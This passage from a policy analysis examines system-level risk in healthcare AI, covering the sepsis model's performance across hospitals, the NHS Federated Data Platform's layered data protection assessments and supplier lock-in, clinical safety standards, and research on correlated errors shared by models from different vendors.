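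The model still performed quite differently across the four systems. For each system, the researchers found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases and then counted the false alarms.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold that catches 60% | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
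| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer. MetroHealth had the least sepsis, which should have meant the most false alarms, but its specificity was so much higher than Michigan's that a larger share of its alerts were correct. With Michigan's specificity, by the formula above, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. So a hospital needs to know its own disease rate and specificity, and it can't get either from the brochure.

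Laboratory speed also mattered. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count has come back yet. Within that hour, 10% of patients with sepsis at Emory and 30% at Michigan already met the definition. The tool could not provide reliable scores for those patients, as much because of how fast the hospital draws and processes blood as because of the software.

### What a local assessment has to cover

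A hospital first has to decide what it wants the tool for, because that determines what counts as an error. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals for over five months, scoring 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the results. They then checked the scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition for federal quality reporting, 0.89 under the one researchers mostly use, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. A hospital that wants better quality ratings and one that wants to find sepsis for a research trial could therefore judge the same product differently.

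The assessment also has to describe the patients department by department, because a hospital-wide average isn't enough. Dutta and colleagues found that predictions over the next eight hours had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly all patients have alarming readings.

Risk also depends on the workflow, meaning who sees the output, when, and what they are supposed to do about it. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within twelve hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. A hospital with a dedicated team might cope with this, but one that sends every alert to a busy ward nurse probably wouldn't. Workflow matters for a drafted discharge letter too, which is safer if the doctor who checks it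 has met the patient.

How staff respond is harder to predict. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for a society of surgeons, warns about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It also describes surgeons who notice the output only when it agrees with them, which makes it useless as a second opinion. A vendor can test for these habits in a laboratory, but only the hospital can see how its own staff behave on night shifts.

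The hospital needs a fallback for when the tool is down or has to be taken out of service, which is easy to neglect. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently side by side, but couldn't because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

The last step is monitoring. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend regular audits, a plan for responding to incidents, and the authority to retrain or withdraw a tool that has got worse. They also want one committee to oversee all of this, because a hospital has no overall view when its departments buy AI separately. DCB0160, a safety standard for NHS organisations in England, partly overlaps with these recommendations.

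Monitoring after launch can make the tool look more accurate than it is, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers later use those orders to help decide whether a patient had sepsis. A silent trial before launch avoids this problem, and Patel and colleagues recommend one as the minimum. But a silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts, so a hospital needs both the trial and monitoring after launch.

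### What one hospital could not see

All nine hospitals in the Lyons study had an AUROC below 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. A hospital that measured only its own AUROC and got 0.72 might have attributed the shortfall to its mix of patients or to chance. Only comparing the hospitals suggests that part of the shortfall was common to all nine and part was local. Patel and colleagues combined eleven hospital-level results from three studies and got an AUROC of 0.65.

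The shortfall did not appear everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives independent results for the first version ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, and Wong and colleagues found 0.84 at one of their four systems. Differences in definition explain some of this variation. But Wong and colleagues also point to likely causes in the model's design, such as using antibiotic orders as a predictor and the outcome Epic chose to train it to predict. Every customer received a model with those design choices. A hospital that noticed the problem could change its threshold or switch off the alerts, but it couldn't fix the formula.

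Finding the problem took years, and by the time the Michigan test came out, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using the model. The Michigan team complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", while Epic said its customers could see the formula and the accuracy figures. Even if all 170 had repeated Michigan's work, somebody would still have had to collect the results. Wong and colleagues report that more than a hundred organisations were still running the original version in August 2025.

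Institutions that tune a model locally still share parts of it. Mass General Brigham's hospitals trained the revised model on their own patients, but Epic had fixed its structure, inputs and training settings. A mistake in any of those would reach every customer, however carefully each one tuned the model.

### Whether small institutions can do this

Many hospitals say they do at least some testing. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* analyses a national survey in which 70.7% of hospitals with predictive models reported checking most or all of them for accuracy in 2024. 56.9% reported checking most or all for bias, and 58.1% reported monitoring models after launch. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, so they may overstate how much testing takes place. In the same survey, 16.8% of hospitals were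 unsure who had built their models, up from 1.0% a year earlier, and these hospitals probably could not have tested them thoroughly.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced health systems evaluate their models much more often than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas do. Hashimoto and colleagues think many hospitals lack the money and technical staff to evaluate models on their own.

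Staff would not solve the whole problem, because small hospitals also lack patients. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, the American term for small, mostly rural hospitals that provide essential local care. Together they had 102 cases of sepsis in 11,215 visits over the whole trial, or about 51 each. The margin of error on a sensitivity estimate is roughly

*1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)*

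where *s* is the sensitivity and *n* the number of patients with the disease. With 51 cases and a sensitivity of 60%, the margin is 13 percentage points either way, so the hospital would know only that its tool catches somewhere between 47% and 73% of cases. Michigan, with 2,552 cases, had a margin of about 2 points. Tuning needs even more data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits, as Patel and colleagues note, and at that pace one of the small hospitals would need almost three years to collect them.

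These two hospitals avoided the problem because they belong to a large group, which trained the model on about 250,000 visits and ran the test for them. An independent hospital has no such group to do this work.

The test takes more work with language models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 34% of US hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries for patients in 2025, and two thirds of those relied solely on their records vendor. A discharge summary has no score to compare with an outcome, so a clinician has to read it against the patient's notes. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in a thousand has serious omissions, a hospital would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no serious omissions. At five minutes each, this would take 250 hours of a clinician's time, and a hospital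 that discharges twenty patients a day would need five months to produce that many summaries.

Much of a local assessment needs no statistics. A small hospital can find out who receives the alerts, how many arrive on a night shift, whether blood results come back in time and what the staff would do without the tool. It will usually have to rely on a larger hospital with similar patients, or on whoever runs the platform, for error rates.

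## How the NHS divided the assessment of its shared platform

Small hospitals on the Federated Data Platform would have to rely on NHS England. In June 2026, 139 trusts were using the platform, and 170 trusts and 35 integrated care boards (the bodies that plan and pay for health services in a region) had signed up, according to the health innovation minister, Preet Kaur Gill, in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). NHS England has published much of its paperwork for the platform, so outsiders can see which risks it assessed centrally and which it left to the trusts.

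### One platform in many copies

According to NHS England's *Overarching data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, each organisation has its own copy of the platform, called an *instance*, which holds its data separately from the others'. NHS England runs the national instances, and each trust or care board runs a local one. All instances use the same underlying software.

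What an instance does depends on its *products*, which are applications for particular jobs. Cancer 360, for example, brings a patient's scans, laboratory results and appointments together so that staff can see where the patient's diagnosis has stalled. Some products run only in the national instances, some only in local ones and some in both. Each product has to serve at least one of five approved purposes, or "use cases":

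- *elective recovery*, which means working through the backlog of planned treatment
- *care coordination* between NHS services
- *vaccination and immunisation*
- *population health management*, or planning services for the people of an area
- *supply chain management*

The instances share two other components. One is the *ontology*, a common set of definitions for things like "patient" and "encounter", which lets a product built for one trust run at another. If the ontology counted cancelled appointments as attended, every product that used appointments would be wrong in the same way at every trust. The other component is NHS-PET, a privacy technology from the company IQVIA that records the data flowing into the platform and can remove names and other identifiers.

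Legal responsibility is divided in the same way. NHS England and each local organisation are joint controllers for the design, governance and service management of the local instance, because NHS England bought the platform, pays for it and manages its security. The local organisation alone is responsible for the data it puts in and what it does with its products.

### The layers of assessment

Data protection law lets one assessment cover many similar uses, and NHS England made good use of this. The overarching data protection impact assessment (DPIA) describes what all instances of the platform have in common, so the narrower assessments don't need to repeat it.

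| Assessment | What it covers | Who completes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overarching DPIA | Software, security and risks common to all instances | NHS England |
| NHS-PET DPIA | The privacy technology | NHS England |
| Ontology DPIA | Filling the common data model with data in the national instance | NHS England |
| National product DPIA | NHS England's own use of one product | NHS England |
| Local product DPIA | One organisation's use of one product | The trust or care board, usually from a template |

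*FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment Local Template* (Holmes and Imoebe, 2025), the template for Cancer 360, is where the trust records which of its computer systems supply the data, how often the data refresh, how staff get and lose access, and what the trust would do if the product were unavailable. For the platform's own security controls, the template refers the trust to the overarching DPIA.

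They also suggest fourteen risks, at least some of which are already rated. For example, the form lists accidental misuse of data as a "remote" possibility and the remaining risk as "low". The trust can change these ratings, and it is responsible for adapting the template or writing its own assessment. But an overworked information officer may well fill in the blanks and leave the ratings alone.

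A template is still better than making 170 trusts describe the same encryption, which many small trusts couldn't do. The drawback is how the layers divide the risks. Holmes and Imoebe explain that the risks in a national product DPIA apply only to NHS England, and those in a local DPIA apply only to local organisations. A faulty update that disables a product at forty trusts doesn't belong in either, so the overarching DPIA is the natural place for it.

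### What NHS England found at the top layer

The overarching DPIA describes twelve risks. The ratings are in a separate table, NHS England's *Risk mitigation and residual risks* (2024), which adds a thirteenth. For each risk, NHS England judged the likelihood of harm (remote, possible or probable) and its severity (minimal, significant or severe) after allowing for the safeguards. It then rated the remaining, or *residual*, risk and decided whether to treat it further or tolerate it.

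| | Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People with access misuse personal data | Remote | Significant | Treat |
| 2 | Organisations keep data too long | Remote | Minimal | Treat |
| 3 | Security policies and procedures are too weak | Remote | Significant | Treat |
| 4 | Technical security is too weak | Remote | Significant | Treat |
| 5 | Nobody has tested the safeguards enough | Remote | Significant | Treat |
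| 6 | Someone identifies people from de-identified data | Remote | Significant | Tolerate |
| 7 | Poor public information damages confidence | Possible | Minimal | Treat |
| 8 | The platform becomes unavailable and delays care | Remote | Significant | Tolerate |
| 9 | Data leak as organisations share them | Remote | Significant | Treat |
| 10 | Poor data quality causes errors | Remote | Significant | Tolerate |
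| 11 | Continuity plans turn out to be inadequate | Remote | Significant | Tolerate |
| 12 | Users log in from outside the UK | Remote | Significant | Treat |
| 13 | Earlier publicity did not fully explain the platform | Possible | Minimal | Tolerate |

The residual rating is "low" for all thirteen. Each rating may be reasonable for a typical problem at a typical trust, but the table has no column for how many organisations a failure would affect at once, which is the main information a system-level assessment would add.

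Platform outage is risk 8 on the list. The safeguards are that Palantir and every organisation that uses the platform must have continuity plans. Risk 11 is that those plans might not be good enough, but its safeguard is circular because it is the same requirement to have plans. NHS England adds that the product DPIAs should consider the matter for critical products, and the Cancer 360 template in turn has a blank space for the trust to describe its local arrangements.

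So the question of what to do in an outage is raised at the top layer, but each trust answers it for itself. None of these documents addresses whether a hundred continuity plans would work at the same time.

The thirteen risks don't include dependence on a single supplier. NHS England did include delays to care from an outage, and losing the supplier could delay care for much longer, although one could argue that supplier dependence is a matter for the contract because a DPIA is about harm to people from the use of their data. There also seems to be a second dependence, on Amazon Web Services, because its security team carries out a configuration review as one of the safeguards for risk 5. The Treasury's regime for critical suppliers covers the company's services to banks but not to hospitals.

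NHS England gives a little attention to effects that arise only in combination. Risk 9 covers the greater chance of leaks when organisations share data, and the main extra safeguard is that no data may move between instances without a sharing agreement. Risk 6 can also arise from products in combination. Suppose one product shows analysts the ages and diagnoses of unnamed patients, and another shows admission dates and postcodes. Neither identifies anyone, but an analyst with both might recognise a village's only 34-year-old with a rare disease. NHS England relies partly on the product DPIAs to catch this, but each of them covers only one product.

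Some controls do work across products. The platform restricts users to data for an approved purpose, so few people should see both screens. A Data Governance Group, whose members come from across the organisations that use the platform, approves each product and could notice that two of them cause problems in combination. The group is probably the closest thing the platform has to a system-level assessor, although its remit is data processing and sharing.

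None of the thirteen risks is about a product that gives the same wrong answer at many trusts. Risk 10 comes closest, but it concerns poor input data, and NHS England makes each organisation responsible for its own data. This omission may be small for a scheduling tool, but it is more serious for a tool that drafts discharge letters.

NHS England could collect the evidence. Trusts that agree already send usage and benefit figures for Cancer 360 to the national instance, where NHS England combines them to judge how well the product works across all instances. User activity logs can go to a national cyber security centre that looks for unusual behaviour. Trusts could presumably send a count of the errors that clinicians correct in the same way.

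### The wrong statement about who had access

In 2026 a mistake came to light in one of the common layers, the National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT). The NDIT is a separate instance in which NHS England collects national data, some of it with patients' names, and prepares it for use elsewhere. NHS England runs more than 400 national data collections through over 25 collection mechanisms and wants the NDIT to take over most of this work.

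NHS England's *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025), approved in July 2025, covers the NDIT. According to it, "Only NHSE Staff with genuine need" would join the group of users with access to identifiable data. NHS England described separating this group from other users as "a strong mitigation" against inappropriate access.

In fact, outside contractors had access too. The story came out in stages:

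- On 12 May 2026, Horton (2026), in *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns*, described internal papers, first reported by the Financial Times, about a new administrative role that would let contractors see identifiable data in the NDIT.
- On 3 June, the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, announced that her office and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had reviewed a DPIA that limited access to NHS staff. Her office had not known about the contractors, and she asked NHS England to explain.
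- Later in June, NHS England admitted the error and apologised. NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification* gives the numbers: three Palantir engineers had administrative access so that they could support the system around the clock, and on 15 June another 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access for particular projects.
- On 16 June, Gill told MPs she was "very sorry that happened".
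- On 28 July, the National Data Guardian (2026) updated her statement. NHS England had told her that the access was technically necessary, and she replied that she was in no position to verify this independently.

In August, NHS England still listed its *NHS Federated Data Platform data protection impact assessment* (2026) as under review.

Gill argued that the mistake lay in the description and did not change who had access. NHS England also pointed to its controls: access is time-limited, officials must reconfirm contractors' administrative access every three months, and an NHS England team audits activity every month. Louis Mosley of Palantir objected to press reports of "unlimited" access. Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) quotes him as saying that the word referred to a technical permission inside one staging environment. None of these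 accounts contains an allegation that an engineer misused a patient's record.

The description was part of the assessment, so the defence is only partly fair. NHS England rated the chance of deliberate misuse by an insider as remote, partly because only a limited number of staff had access. It gave the same rating to the chance that users of de-identified data would accidentally get access to names, relying on the separation between the two groups. The ratings might have been the same if NHS England had included the contractors, but the watchdogs who commented on the document had no chance to consider the contractors.

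NHS England does seem to have considered the contractors elsewhere. In a written answer of 1 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), Gill told Parliament that NHS England had carried out a detailed assessment of the access needed to run the platform safely. An official also told the committee that the platform's public question-and-answer page had been clear on the point since January 2024. The correct information therefore existed, but it was not in the assessment that the watchdogs had reviewed.

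The wrong sentence was not corrected, although the assessment went through twenty numbered versions and the National Data Guardian's office, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection officer and the deputy senior information risk owner all saw drafts. NHS England also named Palantir in the text as a processor of the personal data held in the NDIT. A careful reader could have noticed the inconsistency, but somebody had to look at the list of accounts to find out who really had access, and the National Data Guardian has no power to investigate.

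The mistake matters for shared systems because it was in the NDIT's own DPIA, which covers the parts that its datasets have in common. Each dataset that passes through the NDIT is supposed to have its own DPIA, which refers to the NDIT's for those parts. NHS England listed eight examples, including cancer waiting times, virtual wards (hospital care at home) and the NHS App. Someone writing the assessment for cancer waiting times has no reason to recheck who can log in to the NDIT, because the common layer is meant to save them that work. An error in the common assessment therefore carries over to every assessment that relies on it.

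This is a common-cause failure in the paperwork. Eight assessments that all rely on one statement provide no more evidence for it than one does. The NDIT held only a few datasets in June 2026, so the error had not spread far. If it had been found after the NDIT took over most of the 400 collections, NHS England might have had to recheck hundreds of documents.

The same structure makes corrections easier, at least in principle, because NHS England can fix the statement once and every assessment that refers to it will then refer to the corrected version. But someone still has to check whether the conclusions of those assessments hold.

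### The cost of leaving the supplier

The DPIA's list omits dependence on the supplier, which became the main political argument about the platform in 2026. NHS England bought the platform from a group of companies led by Palantir, in a deal worth up to £330 million over seven years. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that the contract began in March 2024 with a three-year commitment and options to extend. To leave in March 2027, the government had to give notice by December 2026. Campaigners and two parliamentary committees wanted it to leave. Their reasons included Palantir's other activities and the risk of *lock-in*, where a customer can't easily change supplier.

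Witnesses at the June hearing disagreed about how locked in the NHS was. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, described the platform as an off-the-shelf, all-in-one product, whereas places that had built their own systems from separate components could replace one component without breaking the rest. He agreed that the organisations most at risk of lock-in were those that had very little before. These organisations also seem to benefit most from the platform, so checking whether each trust is better off with it would miss the risk of lock-in.

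Officials replied that the NHS owns the intellectual property and the common data model, and can take both to a new supplier. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had studied the contract, pointed out that Palantir keeps the "know-how". Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault, in which customers use the bank's tools to build things in their own deposit boxes. A customer can move to another bank but has to leave some of the tools behind.

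Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief technology officer, told the Health and Social Care Committee that changing supplier could take one to three years, and that the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up. He also said that officials could only work out the risks of a move after choosing the new supplier, because until then they wouldn't know what they were moving to. That is true of the move itself, but NHS England could work out which services would suffer if the platform stopped, and which trusts have no alternative, without knowing the new supplier.

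The government's review concluded in the autumn that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), which drew on a Financial Times report. Foxglove, a campaign group, disputed the four-month premise. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) argued that the contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after it ends, so nobody needed to replace the company in four months.

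Foxglove has a point about the deadline. Almost any national system would be hard to replace in four months, so the finding is weak evidence of how hard it would be in two years. The government was also partly responsible for the deadline. At the June hearing, an official said the previous procurement had taken more than 15 months and couldn't say whether a new supplier could be ready by March 2027.

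On 16 November 2026, the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run for two more years and end in 2029, which makes the end date March 2029. *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tender for the contract's successor will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith said the NHS "must avoid over-dependence" and should not be locked into any single technology.

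If the tender starts in July 2027, it should finish in January 2029, two months before the contract ends. If it starts in December 2027, it will finish around June 2029, three months after the contract ends, and the trusts will still have to move their data and retrain their staff. The bridging support may well be needed. In its planning guidance, NHS England encourages trusts to move towards the platform by 2028–29, the last financial year of the contract, although officials insist this is not a mandate.

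Each of the 139 trusts may have had good reasons to join the platform, and any one of them could probably leave without much trouble to the others. But together they have made the platform difficult for the country to replace, a risk that no trust could have assessed on its own.

### Clinical safety: one standard for makers, another for users

DPIAs are about personal data. The NHS in England has two separate standards for harm to patients from faulty software, both with a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. *DCB0129* applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and *DCB0160* to the organisations that deploy them.

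The two standards require much the same work, one from the manufacturer and the other from the deployer. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. It keeps a *hazard log*, which lists what could go wrong, how it could harm a patient and what the organisation has done about it. It also writes a *safety case*, an argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer gives its safety case to the deployer, which builds on it.

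One possible hazard is a discharge letter that omits a pending test result. The manufacturer would log the hazard, test how often it happens, and perhaps require a clinician to approve every letter. That control works only if the clinician knows the patient and has time to read the letter, which the hospital can check but the manufacturer can't. Under DCB0160, the hospital would therefore log the same hazard, taking its own staffing into account. If it found that one junior doctor approves forty letters at the end of a shift, it would need another control.

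This division is sensible, and it covers more of the aggregate risk than the DPIAs do. A manufacturer has to consider its product at every customer, and should keep doing so after release. The usual risk matrix also ranks harm to several patients above the same harm to one. But the matrix's highest category for the number of patients is "multiple", so a fault that could kill three people at one hospital falls into the same class as one that could kill three hundred across the country.

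The standards also apply to each product separately. If two manufacturers build a discharge tool and a referral tool on the same language model, they write two safety cases, and neither manufacturer has to consider what happens when the model is wrong in both tools. A hospital that buys both could notice that they share a model if the manufacturers disclosed it, but it would see only the effects on its own patients.

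Focus groups of people who work with the standards found in 2025 that the standards fell short on AI, on complex interactions between systems and on work that crosses organisational boundaries. The last two are roughly what a system-level assessment is meant to cover. A consultation followed in 2026, but better wording for each manufacturer and each deployer would only partly close these gaps, because somebody also needs to be responsible for the work that crosses organisations.

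### Half a million users of Copilot

The planned rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 NHS staff will test this arrangement further. Trusts can use Copilot Studio to build their own agents with little or no programming. According to NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) for Copilot Studio, these agents can connect to shared files, databases and outside services, and can both retrieve data and act on them.

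A central assessment of this kind can cover the toolkit but not agents that nobody has built yet. If 170 trusts each built three agents, 510 agents would run on one toolkit, perhaps with only a few underlying models, and each trust would assess its own three. A trust that builds an agent for patient care would be both manufacturer and deployer under the clinical safety standards, so it would check its own work twice. An agent that answers questions about leave and pay would probably fall outside those standards.

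It is unclear who assesses the shared platform as a whole. Neither Microsoft nor any single trust sees enough of it to do so, and the Data Governance Group oversees a different platform.

NHS England is the obvious body to find out whether Copilot and the discharge tool would fail together. It deals with both Microsoft and Palantir, so it could ask them which models and cloud regions they use. It could also ask each trust to list its agents and say how much depends on them.

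NHS England is also promoting these tools, so it has some incentive to find them safe. The NDIT episode showed that it can be mistaken about its own systems, and that outside reviewers with no power to inspect them may not notice. An aggregate assessment by NHS England would be much more convincing if someone independent could check it against the systems themselves.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

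DeepSeek's models spread through Chinese hospitals without a platform operator. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the *weights* of its models, the numbers a model learns in training, so a hospital can download a copy and run it on its own computers. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the models within months of their release in January 2025, some to support diagnosis and treatment decisions.

The hospitals were largely responsible for assessing the models. Zeng, Qin and colleagues, writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, asked whether this was too fast and too soon. They worried about plausible but false answers, and pointed out that running the model on site makes the hospital responsible for security, which many hospitals are poorly equipped to handle.

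If each hospital has its own copy of the model, one copy can fail without stopping the others, and no single update can reach them all at once. But copies with the same weights will tend to make the same mistakes. In England, a trust that finds the discharge tool misreading a drug abbreviation can tell NHS England, which knows who else uses the tool. A hospital that finds such an error in a downloaded model can report it to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek has no complete list of hospitals to warn because anyone can download its weights.

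## Testing whether deployments fail on the same cases and the same people

Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, but evaluators need to measure how often. The basic test is to run the deployments on the same cases, record which cases each one gets wrong, and compare the number they all get wrong with the number expected if their errors were independent.

### Counting joint failures

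Suppose three hospitals test their discharge tools on the same 10,000 patients, and each tool gets 10% of the discharge letters wrong. If the errors are independent, all three tools will fail on about 10 of the same patients (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%). If the tools are identical and always respond in the same way, they will all fail on the same 1,000 patients, even though each hospital still measures a 10% error rate.

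Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this comparison into a *homogenization ratio*:

*homogenization ratio = share of people whom every deployer fails / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)*

where f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k deployers. A ratio of 1 is what independence predicts, and a higher one means that the failures pile up on the same people. If all three tools failed on 200 of the 10,000 patients, the ratio would be 2% divided by 0.1%, or 20.

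The ratio can mislead when failures are rare. If three deployers each err on 10% of cases, it can't exceed 100. If each errs on 1%, it can reach 10,000, even though at most 100 of the 10,000 patients could then suffer all three failures. An assessor should report the number of people who suffer all three as well as the ratio.

The test can cover deployers that do different jobs. An assessor could count the patients who get a bad letter from the hospital, too low a rank from the referral office and also a wrong refusal from a benefits agency. The ambulance service's assistant wouldn't be part of this count because it serves staff, not patients. It could still have an outage at the same time as the others, but checking for that needs a different test.

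Counting joint failures requires linking the same person's results across institutions, which privacy law may prevent. Bommasani and colleagues offer a version of the measure for groups, which needs only each deployer's failure rate for each group. Suppose half the patients are over 75, and all three hospitals fail 15% of them but only 5% of the younger half. The expected share of triple failures is the average of 0.15³ and 0.05³, or 0.175%. Dividing this by the 0.1% expected from the overall failure rate of 10% gives a ratio of 1.75. The group measure detects a shared weakness with older patients, but it does not detect a patient whom every tool fails because she describes her symptoms oddly. In the paper's experiments, the ratio for individuals was generally higher than the ratio for groups.

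### What happened when models shared data or a base model

The same researchers tested whether shared components cause shared failures, starting with training data. One dataset held 1,000 German loan contracts, and another held US Census survey answers from 3.6 million people. Separate models used the census data to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one arm of the experiment, the researchers trained all the models on the same people's data. In the other, they trained each model on data from different people, drawn at random from the same source.

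Models trained on data from the same people generally had more joint failures, though the effect did not appear in every run and the gap closed as the training sets grew. The results are direct evidence that local testing can miss shared failures. Average error rates in the two arms were nearly identical, so an institution that checked only its own model's accuracy could not have told which arm it was in.

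The experiments with a shared base model are closer to the trio's situation, and their results were messier. The researchers adapted a base model to different tasks in several ways:

- *Probing* leaves the base model as it is and trains only a small layer on top, which turns the model's output into an answer.
- *Fine-tuning* retrains all of the base model's parameters for the new task.
- *BitFit* retrains a tiny fraction of them. In these experiments 99.92% stayed the same.

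Bommasani and colleagues expected more joint failures when the adapted models had more in common. With text, probing produced the most, as expected, but BitFit was no worse than fine-tuning, even though it changed very little of the base model. With photographs of celebrities, where one model looked for earrings and another for necklaces, probing again produced more joint failures than fine-tuning. But models that shared no base and learned only from the celebrity photos produced the most. The researchers suspect that these models all learned the same quirks of a narrow dataset, while the base model's broader training protected the others. So two institutions that build separate models from the same narrow records could end up with more shared errors than two that adapt one general model.

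These results are hard to apply directly to the trio because the base models were small ones from before ChatGPT. The text experiments also used unrelated material, such as film reviews and news articles, so they could compare groups but not follow one person from task to task. With those limits, the results suggest that a hospital and a benefits agency that send different instructions to the same commercial model might be at the high end for shared failures, since they leave its parameters unchanged, which resembles probing more than fine-tuning.

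There is also some evidence that instructions alone make a difference. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt, and found that changing the prompt produced some diversity even in a single model's predictions. The prompts they compared were for the same task, and nobody has shown how much the errors diverge when the task changes too.

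### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial products rather than laboratory models. It used an existing audit of systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++. These systems recognised emotions in faces, understood spoken commands or judged whether a text was positive. The audit tested three competing systems on each of eleven datasets. The systems are now old, but the result is a useful historical baseline because the products came from rival companies.

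On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The expected shares and ratios below are calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three systems | Expected to fail at all three | Failed at all three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB, emotions in faces | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
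| DIGIT, spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI, positive or negative text | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| AMNIST, spoken commands | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | About 200 |

AMNIST has by far the highest ratio and the fewest joint failures. All three systems were wrong on the same 60 or so recordings out of 30,000, and fewer than one such recording would be expected by chance. DIGIT's ratio is only 5, but for more than one recording in eight, every commercial system in the audit was wrong.

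The rate at which all three systems failed together was often roughly half the error rate of the best system. So when the best system failed someone, there was about an even chance that both rivals would fail them too, which makes switching to a competitor a poor remedy.

Updates didn't help these people much. Amazon's system improved on the WAIMAI texts between 2020 and 2021. Among the texts that both rivals got wrong, it corrected 78 but made new mistakes on another 78, so the number of joint failures did not change. Across all the improvements in the audit, both other systems had failed on about 10% of the cases that were corrected, compared with 27% of the cases that the improving system could have corrected. A provider can therefore report a better average after an update while the people whom every system fails are no better off.

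### Language models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* applies a similar test to far more models. It uses two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard questions. The leaderboard from the company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042.

For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models guessing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against a chance level of 12.7%.

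This quantity differs from the homogenization ratio. It measures whether a second model would expose the first one's mistake. Because it covers only cases where both models failed, it does not measure how often they fail together. If two models misread a drug abbreviation differently, a pharmacist who sees both letters will notice the conflict, but if they misread it the same way, the second letter will seem to confirm the first.

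Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, were similar in size, or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often. On Helm, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added more than 5. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety in errors than one who picks at random.

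Models sold under different companies' names can also fail in the same way. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. If a hospital had bought one and a referral office the other, they would have recorded two independent suppliers.

Shared errors also weaken the popular safeguard of having one model check another's work. When the researchers used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Judges often overrated models from their own company the most. A hospital that uses AI to audit its AI-written letters would also need clinicians to check a sample to find out how much the audit misses.

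In the paper's hiring simulation, 20 models from five companies scored 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and each firm interviewed a quarter of the applicants. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' interview decisions had been independent.

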